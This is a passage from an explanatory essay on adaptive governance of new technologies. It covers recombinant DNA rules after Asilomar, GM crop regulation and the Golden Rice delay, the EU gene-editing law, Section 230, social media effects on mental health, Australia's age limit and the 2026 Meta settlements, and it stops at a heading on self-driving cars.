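| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
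| April 1982 | Advance review for certain experiments; rules still mandatory for institutions with NIH money |

About 80 percent of studies used the E. coli strain K-12, so the 1981 exemption freed most American research from the guidelines. Some committee members wanted to make the guidelines voluntary, but in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory.

The experiments designed to measure risk came late. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into weakened K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. Polyoma infects mice easily, but bacteria that carried its DNA on a plasmid did not infect them. Opponents had sued to stop the study, and Rowe and Martin had to do it in a P4 laboratory. They published in 1979, after the main revision, and NIH finished its first formal plan for assessing risk that September. The 1978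 changes therefore rested mostly on expert judgment and the absence of accidents.

Ordinary research also helped. In 1977 biologists discovered that animal genes contain stretches that a cell has to cut out before it can make a protein. Bacteria cannot do this, so a bacterium that picked up a random animal gene would rarely make the protein. Recombinant DNA experiments contributed to this finding, so scientists were learning by doing while keeping the risk low.

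Of the elements in the definition of adaptive governance, the system had a responsible body and, after 1978, a working procedure, but it never had a trigger. Nobody had said in advance which result would justify loosening a rule, and the critics could always ask for more evidence.

### Cambridge and Congress

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month moratorium on P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a board of residents, including a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil. According to Talbot, none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few added restrictions, and the council agreed in February 1977. The board reached much the same conclusion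 as the experts, although scientists had feared that laypeople would shut the work down.

Several other towns and two states, New York and Maryland, made the guidelines mandatory. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills in 1977, by Talbot's count. Some would have stopped all recombinant research until a risk assessment was complete, and others would have licensed laboratories. The first and most modest came from Fredrickson's staff, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. It would have overridden local rules only temporarily. Two bills got through committee, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Members disagreed about whether towns could set stricter rules than Washington, and scientists lobbied hard against the penalties.

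As a result, no national law required private companies to follow the guidelines. NIH invited them to comply voluntarily, and by 1983, 51 companies had registered their safety committees. Companies also asked permission to exceed the 10-litre limit for products such as human insulin, and NIH gave it after review. A statute would have applied the guidelines to all private companies, but Congress would then have had to pass another law to loosen the rules.

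### The argument about Asilomar

Admirers hold that the scientists' early caution earned public trust with little sacrifice. The pause lasted about seven months, and no new epidemic has come from recombinant research. Fredrickson thought scientists facing such uncertainty again should respond the same way. But years of lawsuits and angry hearings came between Asilomar and that trust, and the tension eased after NIH added members from outside science to its committee.

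It is also hard to judge how much research the precautions held back, because nobody has measured it. In 1978 a Harvard team had to travel to a high-security laboratory in England to try to copy the human insulin gene. Genentech, a company that Boyer had co-founded in 1976, faced lighter requirements because it built its insulin genes from chemicals. Some scientists had complained before the pause that precautions would hold back research. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who argued at a 1973 meeting on tumour viruses that people who wanted to control cancer should accept some risk, even of several deaths. Watson replied that those who died could easily be people with no part in the research.

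Watson and other critics came to see the episode as a false alarm, and Talbot agrees that scientists initially overestimated the hazards. That does not make the pause a mistake, since they could not have known in 1974 how the experiments would turn out, but they could have asked the infection specialists sooner. Because the outcome was good, the system never had to tighten a rule after an accident, and its record shows only how it recovered from excessive caution.

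Other critics object to the organisers' choice of questions. David Baltimore, who opened the conference, set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes so that participants could concentrate on laboratory safety. Science for the People, an activist group, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely alone. Fredrickson records no formal discussion of the letter. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* finds that the public in the United States and Germany was already debating human genetic engineering in the early 1970s. The narrow agenda probably made it possible to reach agreement in four days, but it left the military and ethical questions to others.

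Weapons were the most serious omission. The international convention banning biological weapons took effect on March 26, 1975, a month after Asilomar. In June 1982 NIH's advisory committee declined to add its own ban on using recombinant DNA for weapons because it thought the convention was enough. But the Soviet Union, which had signed the convention and sent scientists to Asilomar, was secretly running a huge weapons programme that used genetic engineering.

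The fiftieth anniversary in 2025 revived these arguments. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) marked the conference and the Biological Weapons Convention together. *Money and murder*, an essay republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, credits Asilomar with safety protocols that influenced rules worldwide, but its subtitle refers to "the dark side" of the meeting. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) portrays Berg as reluctant to say whether he regretted raising the alarm. Scientists, ethicists and others met again at Asilomar in February 2025, and this time biological weapons were on the programme.

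### What made the rules workable

In 1974 relatively few laboratories could do these experiments, and their leaders knew one another. Berg could invite a large part of the field to one conference, and a scientist who broke the pause would have had trouble hiding it or publishing the results. By 1983 thousands of laboratories used the technique.

NIH paid for most of the American research, so it could enforce guidelines by threatening to withhold grants, without waiting for Congress. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the agency promoting the research should not also regulate it. NIH did have a conflict of interest, although its critics mostly complained that it moved too slowly. People who cite Asilomar when calling for a pause in AI development have no comparable funder to turn to.

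Testing the main fear also cost little compared with drug trials or river defences. Most experiments used the same strain of bacteria, K-12, so evidence that it could not survive in the gut or cause disease applied to all of them. Researchers could test this in days or weeks by feeding the strain to animals or volunteers. They had no quick test for what a recombinant organism might do in a field or a river.

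Finally, few people stood to lose money in 1974. But Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method that November, while the pause was still in force, and by 1980 companies were racing to make insulin and interferon. NIH had built its system before these companies had much to lose from it, and was already loosening the rules when they entered the field.

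## Genetically modified crops in Europe and the United States

By the mid-1980s, companies wanted to grow genetically modified (GM) crops in open fields, which the laboratory rules of the 1970s had at first forbidden. American and European officials had much the same evidence about these crops but set up opposite systems to regulate them.

### Product or process

The White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology in June 1986. It left regulation to existing agencies under existing laws, on the premise that a plant's risk depends on its traits, whatever method produced them. The Department of Agriculture would check whether a crop could become a plant pest. The Environmental Protection Agency would treat a crop that makes its own insecticide as a pesticide, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would oversee food safety. In 1992 the FDA decided that most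 genetically modified foods needed no approval before sale and invited companies to consult it voluntarily.

In practice, the method used to modify a crop still affected whether it was reviewed. The US Department of Agriculture reviewed most early GM crops because their developers had used DNA from a bacterium that causes plant disease. Developers who avoided such DNA could sometimes avoid the review.

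The European Union's Directive 90/220 (1990) required approval before anyone could release or sell an organism whose genes had been altered in a way that does not happen naturally. A company applied to one member state, which assessed the risks. If other states objected, national representatives voted, and the European Commission decided if they could not agree. Directive 2001/18 replaced this law in 2001, adding compulsory monitoring after sale and a ten-year limit on approvals. It exempted an older method, mutagenesis, in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and keep any useful mutations, because people had eaten such crops safely for decades.

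### The halt on approvals

The EU approved several GM crops under the first directive but stopped approving them in October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, which together had enough votes to block an approval, said they would do so until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. The Commission could have broken the deadlock but did not. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe the halt as a political decision to wait for a more rigorous system. It was never written into law, and EU officials later denied that it existed.

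The halt was to last until the EU passed labelling and tracing rules, so no field trial result could have shortened it. The EU adopted the rules in September 2003, and approvals resumed in 2004 with a sweet maize called Bt-11, as IISD records.

Most approvals since then have been for imports, and European livestock eat millions of tonnes of imported GM soya every year. European farmers grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998, and most of it is in Spain. A 2015 law lets national governments ban cultivation without showing that the crop poses a risk, and more than half of them have done so.

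### The trade ruling

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. According to a WTO summary (2006), the panel's September 2006 report found that a general halt had existed from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused "undue delay". The panel also found undue delay in the handling of 24 of the 27 individual products at issue.

The panel also ruled against bans that some member states had kept on crops the EU had approved. WTO rules allow provisional restrictions when there is too little evidence for a risk assessment. The EU's scientific committees had already assessed these crops, so the governments could not justify their bans on that ground.

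The panel left the larger questions about precaution open, as the law professor Sungjoon Cho explains in ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*. It treated the halt as part of how the EU ran its approval procedure, not as a safety measure, so it did not have to decide whether a halt must be based on a risk assessment. The EU had cited the precautionary principle in the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on trade in GM organisms, but the panel held that the treaty did not apply because none of the complainants had joined it. The panel declined to decide whether precaution is a general principle of international law, an issue it called "complex" and "unsettled". It also did not rule on whether GM crops are safe, and the complainants had not challenged the EU's approval law.

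A government could therefore still require advance approval, provided it finished the procedure. The ruling changed little in practice because the EU had already resumed approvals.

### What farmers gained

American farmers began planting GM soybeans, maize and cotton widely in 1996, and researchers soon had data from many countries. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies that compared GM crops with non-GM crops on farms or in field trials. Some of the GM crops carried a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), which makes the plant poisonous to certain insects. Others could survive a herbicide, usually glyphosate, so farmers could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. The table gives the average percentage differences, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

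| Outcome | All GM crops | Insect-resistant | Herbicide-tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | +22 (16 to 27) | +25 (18 to 31) | +9 (2 to 17) |
| Pesticide quantity | −37 (−48 to −26) | −42 (−52 to −31) | +2 (−20 to 25) |
| Pesticide cost | −39 (−47 to −31) | −43 (−52 to −35) | −25 (−34 to −17) |
| Farmer profit | +68 (46 to 90) | +69 (46 to 91) | +64 (−25 to 153) |

The profit figures include the higher price of GM seed. Klümper and Qaim found no significant difference between industry-funded studies and the rest, although critics had suspected that industry money inflated such results. Journal articles reported yield gains 12 percentage points higher than other publications did. Klümper and Qaim attributed this to weak methods in some of the unpublished work, but journals may also be more likely to publish large effects. They could not give more weight to the more precise studies because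 many studies did not report sample sizes.

These averages are a poor guide to what European farmers lost. Profit gains were about 60 percentage points higher in developing countries than in rich ones, where farmers already controlled pests fairly well. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no clear sign that American yields had risen faster since GM crops arrived.

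The estimated reduction in pesticide use is also smaller when researchers weight it by hectares instead of averaging across studies. Brookes (2026), in *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024*, estimates that GM crops reduced the weight of pesticide applied worldwide by 6.5 percent, compared with 37 percent in the meta-analysis. A likely reason is that 108 of the meta-analysis's 121 observations on pesticide quantity came from insect-resistant crops, whereas herbicide-tolerant crops cover a large share of the land. In a companion paper, Brookes, an agricultural consultant, estimates that GM crops raised farm income by an average of $106 a hectare.

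### Safety, and the weeds that adapted

The National Academies committee compared long-term health trends in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten very little. It looked at cancer, obesity, diabetes and several other conditions, and found no difference that it could link to GM food. A comparison this crude could miss a small effect, but it was possible only because western Europeans had eaten so little GM food. The United States had similarly learned from other countries' use of thalidomide. The committee concluded that GM foods on sale were no riskier to eat than their conventional counterparts. The Commission had reached a similar view in 2010 after funding more than 130 research projects.

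*Biosafety Regulatory Reviews and Leeway to Operate* says the committee found little evidence of environmental or agronomic harm. That summary is too generous, because the committee also called the evolution of resistance in weeds and insects a major agricultural problem.

Weeds develop resistance to glyphosate through selection. A few weeds in a large field may carry a mutation that lets them survive it. If the farmer sprays nothing else year after year, the offspring of those weeds take over. Scientists confirmed glyphosate-resistant horseweed in Delaware soybean fields in 2000, and more damaging weeds later became resistant too. Farmers went back to older herbicides, and companies sold new crops that also tolerated those. One of them, the herbicide dicamba, drifted onto neighbouring farms and damaged an estimated 3.6 million acres of soybeans in 2017.

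The EPA had planned for the same problem in insects. It required farmers who planted Bt maize or cotton to grow a "refuge" of non-Bt plants nearby. The rare insects that survive the Bt crop mostly mate with the many susceptible ones from the refuge. If resistance is recessive, their offspring die on the Bt plants. The EPA also required monitoring and limited how long its approvals lasted. Refuges delayed resistance in several pests, although rootworms in Iowa were surviving Bt maize by 2009.

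The EPA could impose these conditions because it regarded a Bt plant as a pesticide. Herbicide-tolerant plants are not pesticides, and no agency required farmers to vary their weed control. The United States therefore had an adaptive rule for insect resistance to Bt but left farmers and seed companies to manage herbicide resistance in weeds.

Europe's focus on how crops are bred did not fit the problem of herbicide-resistant weeds either. Weeds adapt to the herbicide however the tolerant crop was bred, and the directive exempts mutagenesis, which breeders have also used to produce herbicide-tolerant crops.

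### Golden Rice

The best-known estimate of the losses from delay comes from India and concerns Golden Rice, which carries added genes that make its grains produce beta-carotene. The body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. According to UNCTAD, the United States told the WTO panel that Europe's halt had encouraged some developing countries to restrict GM crops.

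Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, used Arrow and Fisher's option value to ask how costly approval must have looked to India's government. Let $V$ be the net benefit of approving the rice, which they put at $2.76 billion, and $G$ the cost that officials fear, whether environmental or political. Approving at once is worth $V - G$. Alternatively, officials can wait for information that arrives at a rate of $h$ a year and shows, with probability $q$, that the fear was unfounded. With a discount rate of $\mu$, waiting is the better choice if

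$$G > V\left(1 - \frac{qh}{\mu + h}\right).$$

Wesseler and Zilberman assumed even odds ($q = 0.5$), an average wait of ten years ($h = 0.1$) and a discount rate of about 3 percent. Under these assumptions, officials must have feared a cost of at least $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year for a decade. Wesseler and Zilberman also calculated that India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life by not introducing the rice in 2002.

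The dollar figure is inferred from the delay, since nobody measured what officials feared. Both that figure and the estimate of lost life assume that officials had a finished product to approve. Critics, including the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone, replied that the rice was not ready in 2002. The first version contained little beta-carotene, a much richer one appeared only in 2005, and breeders then had to cross the trait into local varieties.

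Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) replied in *Golden Rice*, defending 2002 as the date experienced breeders had expected. They also argued that regulation had slowed the breeding because each insertion of the genes needed its own approval. Breeders therefore picked one insertion and crossed it into one variety after another, when they could have modified many varieties in parallel. Other critics pointed to vitamin supplements and better diets, and Wesseler and Zilberman answered that vitamin A deficiency persists in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa despite these measures.

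Regulation probably slowed the rice, but the reply does not separate that delay from the technical one. If, for example, farmers could not have had a good variety before 2008, the loss up to 2012 would be less than half the published figure. That loss would still be large, and about three-quarters of the estimated health benefits come from preventing deaths and permanent eye damage, which are irreversible. The argument for keeping options open is therefore also an argument against delay here. The Philippines approved the rice for farmers in 2021, but an appeals court revoked the permit in April 2024, citing a lack of scientific certainty about its safety.

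### The case for European caution

Europeans had a recent reason to distrust official reassurances. For years British ministers had told the public that beef from herds with BSE, or "mad cow disease", was safe. In March 1996 they announced that the disease had probably spread to people, and 178 people in Britain have since died of it. American GM soybeans reached European ports that autumn, mixed with ordinary ones. In Kaivanto's model, a public that doesn't trust the science behaves as if $d'$ were zero, so another favourable study will not change its mind.

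European shoppers also had little to gain, because most of the early crops saved farmers money or work but offered consumers nothing they would notice. This comes close to meeting Stephen Gardiner's condition that people should care little about the gains they give up, though the condition does not hold for children short of vitamin A.

Many Europeans wanted the choice to avoid GM food whether or not it was dangerous, which requires labels and separate supply chains. Keeping crops separate is hard. In 2000, StarLink, a Bt maize that the EPA had approved only for animals because it might cause allergies, turned up in taco shells in the United States. Government scientists tested people who had reported reactions and found no sign of an allergy to the maize, but the recall was expensive.

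Critics also objected to who owns the seed. Four companies now sell about half of the world's commercial seed, and farmers are generally not allowed to save and replant patented GM varieties. Safety reviews cannot fix this, and expensive ones can make it worse by favouring companies that can afford them. Europe's caution about GM crops did not prevent consolidation, since the German company Bayer bought the American seed company Monsanto in 2018.

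### Gene editing and a ten-year revision

Gene editing, mainly with CRISPR, a tool introduced in 2012, lets breeders change a plant's DNA at a chosen place, often without adding genes from another species. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the mutagenesis exemption in the EU's GM directive did not cover techniques developed mostly after 2001. A plant with one deliberate edit therefore needed full GM approval, even though plants with thousands of random mutations from radiation remained exempt. The court based its ruling on the directive's wording and precautionary purpose, so only legislators could change the result.

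They took eight years, as a timeline from the European Commission shows:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | The court rules |
| November 2019 | National governments ask the Commission for a study |
| April 2021 | The study finds the GM law unfit for some edited plants |
| July 2023 | The Commission proposes a new law |
| June 17, 2026 | Parliament and national governments adopt it |
| July 16, 2026 | It enters into force |
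| July 17, 2028 | It starts to apply |

One of the study's arguments was that a law based on how plants are made is hard to enforce, because laboratories often cannot tell an edited plant from one that acquired the same mutation by chance.

The European Parliament and Council's new law, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), creates two categories of plants. Category 1 covers those that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. An edit may delete any amount of DNA but may insert or replace no more than 20 DNA letters, and each protein-coding stretch may contain at most three such edits. Breeders may also insert longer sequences from plants they could have crossed with the crop. A plant may have no more than 20 changes in total for each basic set of chromosomes. Once officials verify that it meets these limits, it is exempt from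 the GM rules.

Category 2 covers the other edited plants, which still need a risk assessment and approval. According to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), food from category 2 plants must carry labels, and national governments may ban their cultivation. Category 1 plants need a label only on the seed. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

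Crops edited to tolerate herbicides or make a known insecticide always fall into category 2. Legislators gave as one reason resistant weeds, a harm that decades of American farming had revealed. They also moved towards the American principle of judging the product. AgNavigator's *EU embraces 'product-based' gene editing rules* (2026) notes that Bayer, Syngenta and Corteva, three of the largest seed companies, had long wanted this. Crops with genes from unrelated species stay under the old law, which legislators saw no need to change.

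The reform barely passed among national governments. Managing IP's *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028* reports that the 18 states in favour had about 66 percent of the EU's population, just above the 65 percent minimum. Germany's consumer federation accused the Commission of "watering down" risk assessment, according to Ingredients Network. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) reports the complaint that Parliament failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

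As of December 2026, the law is in force but does not yet apply, so edited plants remain under the old GM rules. The European Commission's *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* schedules adoption of the detailed requirements for early 2028. Breeders will be able to use the new route almost exactly ten years after the ruling. England, which no longer needed other countries' agreement after leaving the EU, passed a similar law in 2023 and detailed regulations in 2025, according to Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026).

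The US Department of Agriculture moved faster than the EU. It rewrote its own regulations in 2020 to exempt many gene-edited plants, but a federal court struck down the new rules in December 2024. The EU's slower route produced a statute, which is harder to overturn.

The statute also provides for its own revision. The Commission must monitor its effects and study whether patents on edited plants keep breeders and farmers from getting seed. If they do, it must propose binding safeguards "where appropriate", a condition the Commission itself interprets. It can adjust some technical details itself unless Parliament or the national governments object. It must also report three to seven years after the first decision on a plant and complete a full evaluation two to three years after that. If the first decision comes in late 2028, the evaluation will arrive between about 2033 and 2038, and any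 new law would come after that.

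## The internet and social media: rules left until later

The European Union required companies to get approval before anyone could plant a GM crop. In the 1990s the United States did the opposite with the internet, letting companies launch services without permission and leaving most rules until later. Defenders of permissionless innovation cite this policy more than any other.

### Section 230 and the 1997 Framework

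Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in February 1996, partly in response to a 1995 court ruling. A New York judge had decided that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory message because it screened its message boards and so resembled a publisher. An earlier court had cleared CompuServe, a rival that did not screen. Under these two rulings, a company was safest from liability if it did not screen users' messages.

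Under Section 230, courts may not treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of what somebody else posts, so a person harmed by a post can sue its author but usually not the website. A service is also not liable for removing offensive material in good faith. The main exceptions are federal criminal law, intellectual property and, since 2018, some claims about sex trafficking. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that the protection holds even after a victim has told the company that a post is false.

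In July 1997 the Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which set out five principles:

1. The private sector should lead.
2. Governments should avoid undue restrictions on online business.
3. Where governments have to act, they should aim for simple, predictable and minimal law.
4. They should not assume that rules for telephones, radio and television fit the internet.
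5. The same principles should apply across borders.

The Framework also opposed new taxes and tariffs on online trade. One of its arguments was that regulations were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted", which is the pacing problem. The Framework was not a law, but the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997) records that President Clinton directed federal agencies to follow its principles. *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997), a law firm's newsletter, reports that Ira Magaziner, the adviser in charge, called the Framework a commitment by government not to act.

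The Framework came closer to adaptive governance on electronic payments. It recommended monitoring experiments case by case and accepted that the government might later have to protect consumers, but it set no condition for moving from monitoring to intervention.

Congress did make an early exception for children. A 1998 law required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting data from anyone under 13. Social networks mostly responded by setting a minimum age of 13 and taking users' word for their age.

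### Thierer's argument

Adam Thierer argues that officials in the 1990s could not have foreseen what people would do with the internet, so detailed rules would have blocked services nobody had yet imagined. Pethokoukis, in *The negative feedback loop that could “doom” AI*, quotes Thierer's observation that America has no "Federal Computer Commission" and relies on laws that long predate digital technology. Pethokoukis also quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who says regulators at the time often admitted how little they could predict.

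The other half of the argument is soft law, which Thierer says includes codes of conduct, technical standards, private certification and agency guidance. In the 1990s and 2000s, courts struck down most attempts to restrict what children could see online, ruling that they violated free speech. Companies and officials instead developed age ratings and parental controls, and six task forces or commissions studied online safety between 2000 and 2010. Thierer notes that many of the concerns they studied later faded, but concedes that this was partly because newer concerns replaced them.

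Lawsuits are supposed to back up soft law, but Section 230 blocked many potential lawsuits against social media companies. For about two decades, these companies faced few rules before launching a product and little liability afterwards. This was a weaker system than the one permissionless innovation describes.

### Whether light rules explain American success

In *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014), the law professor Anupam Chander argues that Section 230 and lenient copyright and privacy law gave American internet companies their advantage over rivals in Europe and Asia. The effect of Section 230 is hard to test because the law applied to the whole country at once, before most of the industry existed. Economists have learned more from changes to other rules.

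Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker (2011) studied a European privacy law that limited the tracking of internet users. After it took effect, banner advertisements in Europe became about 65 percent less effective, relative to those elsewhere, at getting people to say they would buy a product. Josh Lerner (2011) studied an American ruling that reduced the copyright risk of storing customers' recordings remotely. Lerner estimated that the ruling brought American cloud computing companies at least $728 million in extra venture capital over two and a half years.

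Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman (2021) found that European technology start-ups received fewer and smaller investments relative to American ones after the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store and concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of them to leave and halved the rate at which new ones appeared.

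These studies support Thierer's view that rules can discourage investment and new firms, but they mostly leave out what people gained from better privacy. The GDPR also cannot explain why Google and Facebook are American, because both dominated their markets before it existed.

There are several rival explanations for the American lead:

- **Capital.** A 1979 change in federal rules let American pension funds invest in venture capital, which Europe had far less of.
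- **Market size.** An American start-up in 1997 could reach about 270 million people who mostly shared a language and a legal system.
- **Research funding.** The Framework itself acknowledges that government helped finance the early internet. Google grew out of a Stanford research project with federal funding.
- **A head start.** Intel, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco were all established before 1996.

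The legal difference was also smaller than it may seem, because from 2000 European law protected website operators from liability for users' posts until they learned the material was illegal. China's largest internet companies grew under censorship and much stricter liability, though with protection from foreign competitors. Light rules probably helped American companies that depend on strangers' posts, such as YouTube, but nobody has shown how much of the overall American lead those rules explain.

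### Effects on mental health

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other colleges in stages. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used that timing in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022). They compared changes in students' answers to a national health survey at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes at colleges still waiting for it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22 percent of the effect of losing a job. Students seemed to suffer from comparing themselves unfavourably with others. Facebook had no mobile app then, so the result may not apply to younger teenagers using today's products.

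Experiments on adults have found effects of similar size. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks, which improved their well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. In a larger experiment during the 2020 election, deactivating Facebook improved users' emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and deactivating Instagram improved it by 0.04.

Other researchers see little to worry about. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being. Christopher Ferguson (2024) combined 27 experiments and could not distinguish the average effect from zero. In *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) note that reviews of reviews have found only small associations.

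Many of these figures are closer together than the dispute suggests. If technology use explains 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, the correlation is $\sqrt{0.004} \approx 0.06$ in size, so a teenager whose technology use is one standard deviation higher would have well-being about 0.06 standard deviations lower. Researchers disagree partly about whether an effect that small matters. Suppose one teenager in ten has symptoms bad enough to need help, and symptoms follow a bell curve. An increase of 0.085 standard deviations in average symptoms would raise that share to about 11.6 percent, or 16,000 more teenagers in every million.

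Experiments that take a few people off a platform also cannot measure what happens when an entire school joins it. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found that university students wanted about $59 to leave TikTok on their own for four weeks, but would pay $28 on average to have other students leave with them. Many were using TikTok mainly because everyone else was. This is the kind of harm that Gans described, which laboratory testing would miss, and it gives governments a reason to set limits for a whole age group.

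### Australia's age limit

Australia's parliament set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, and the law took effect on December 10, 2025. Platforms must take reasonable steps to keep younger children from holding accounts, but children and parents face no penalty. Platforms restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks, according to Digital Watch's *Australia’s social media age limit prompts restrictions on millions of under-16 accounts*. That is more than twice the number of Australians aged 10 to 15, so many of the accounts were probably duplicates or unused.

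Surveys found a smaller change. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, questioned more than 4,000 families before the law took effect and about 1,000 of them again three months later. Its *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives most of the results, and Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) adds the figures for overall use.

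| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 10–15 with an account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children using social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who said most of their peers use it | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware of their child's recent use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Half of the children who still had accounts said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Most children reported little or no change in their well-being. Fewer children than before thought their peers used social media, which is more encouraging for the law's supporters because an age limit is partly meant to relieve peer pressure.

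A separate study by Barnes, Hall and colleagues, *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (2026), followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17. More than 85 percent of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months (Xinhua, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact*, 2026), and some used fake accounts or other people's. Both studies mainly measured how well platforms enforced the limit, so they cannot settle whether it would help if it were well enforced. The regulator is investigating five platforms, and the government plans to double the maximum fine to A$99 million.

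The weak start illustrates the Collingridge dilemma. Australia had to remove millions of accounts from children who were used to having them, with age checks that platforms had not needed before. But the law is more adaptive than the American policy of the 1990s, because the regulator is repeating its surveys for two years and an independent review is due by December 2027. However, the law does not specify which findings should lead to a looser or tighter limit.

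Other governments have not waited for that review. Britain tested three restrictions on small groups of teenagers: a limit of 15 minutes a day, a curfew from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., and removal of the apps. The UK Government's *Social media restriction pilots* (2026) describes the study as exploratory and not designed to establish causal effects. The prime minister announced a ban in June 2026, after the trial period ended.

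### The 2026 trials

In the United States, the late response has come mostly through the courts. Thousands of plaintiffs accuse social media companies of designing their products to addict children, with features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. Some of these cases have got past Section 230, which generally protects companies from liability for what other people post, because they target the companies' own designs.

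In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Meta has appealed. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that the second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection in November, when Snap became the last defendant to settle.

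The states obtained much larger changes. In August, about a week into a federal trial, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. By default, users under 18 will be limited to two hours a day, with no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift these restrictions, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

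The settlement has a trigger for stricter terms, but it depends on what Meta's competitors do, not on evidence of whether the limits help or harm teenagers. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent duties, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour, the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and Meta owes about another $5 billion. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, add that this condition can lapse if a popular new app enters the market. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data, though the reports will probably stay confidential.

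In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a further $25 billion for misleading users about privacy and hate speech. Meta says it will appeal, but the case was not about addiction. The other outcomes do not settle the scientific dispute either, because the Los Angeles jury judged one woman's case and the settlements left causation open.

### What an adaptive design could have required

The American policy was not adaptive governance. Section 230 has no expiry date, the Framework named no finding that would end the government's restraint, and no agency had a duty to track how social media affected users' health. The task forces could only make recommendations.

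Monitoring would have been fairly cheap. Braghieri and colleagues used survey answers students gave while Facebook was spreading, so an agency could have made a similar comparison more than a decade before they published theirs. Companies also did their own research, but regulators had no routine way to see or check it. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that Facebook had written on an internal slide in 2019 that Instagram worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems.

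Congress could have kept its light rules and added the missing parts of the loop:

1. Large platforms would give independent researchers data on how minors use them, as the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 now requires of the largest services.
2. If several good studies found harm to minors above an agreed size, default time limits and night blocks would take effect.
3. The limits would lapse if later studies found that they did not help.
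4. A named agency would run the reviews, and Section 230 would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

Courts might have struck down some of these limits. In 2011 the Supreme Court overturned California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state could not show that the games caused harm. Monitoring could have supplied the kind of evidence that California lacked. Choosing the trigger would have been harder, because people who accept an effect of 0.085 standard deviations can still disagree about whether it justifies a restriction.

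## Self-driving cars in California: permits that widen and narrow

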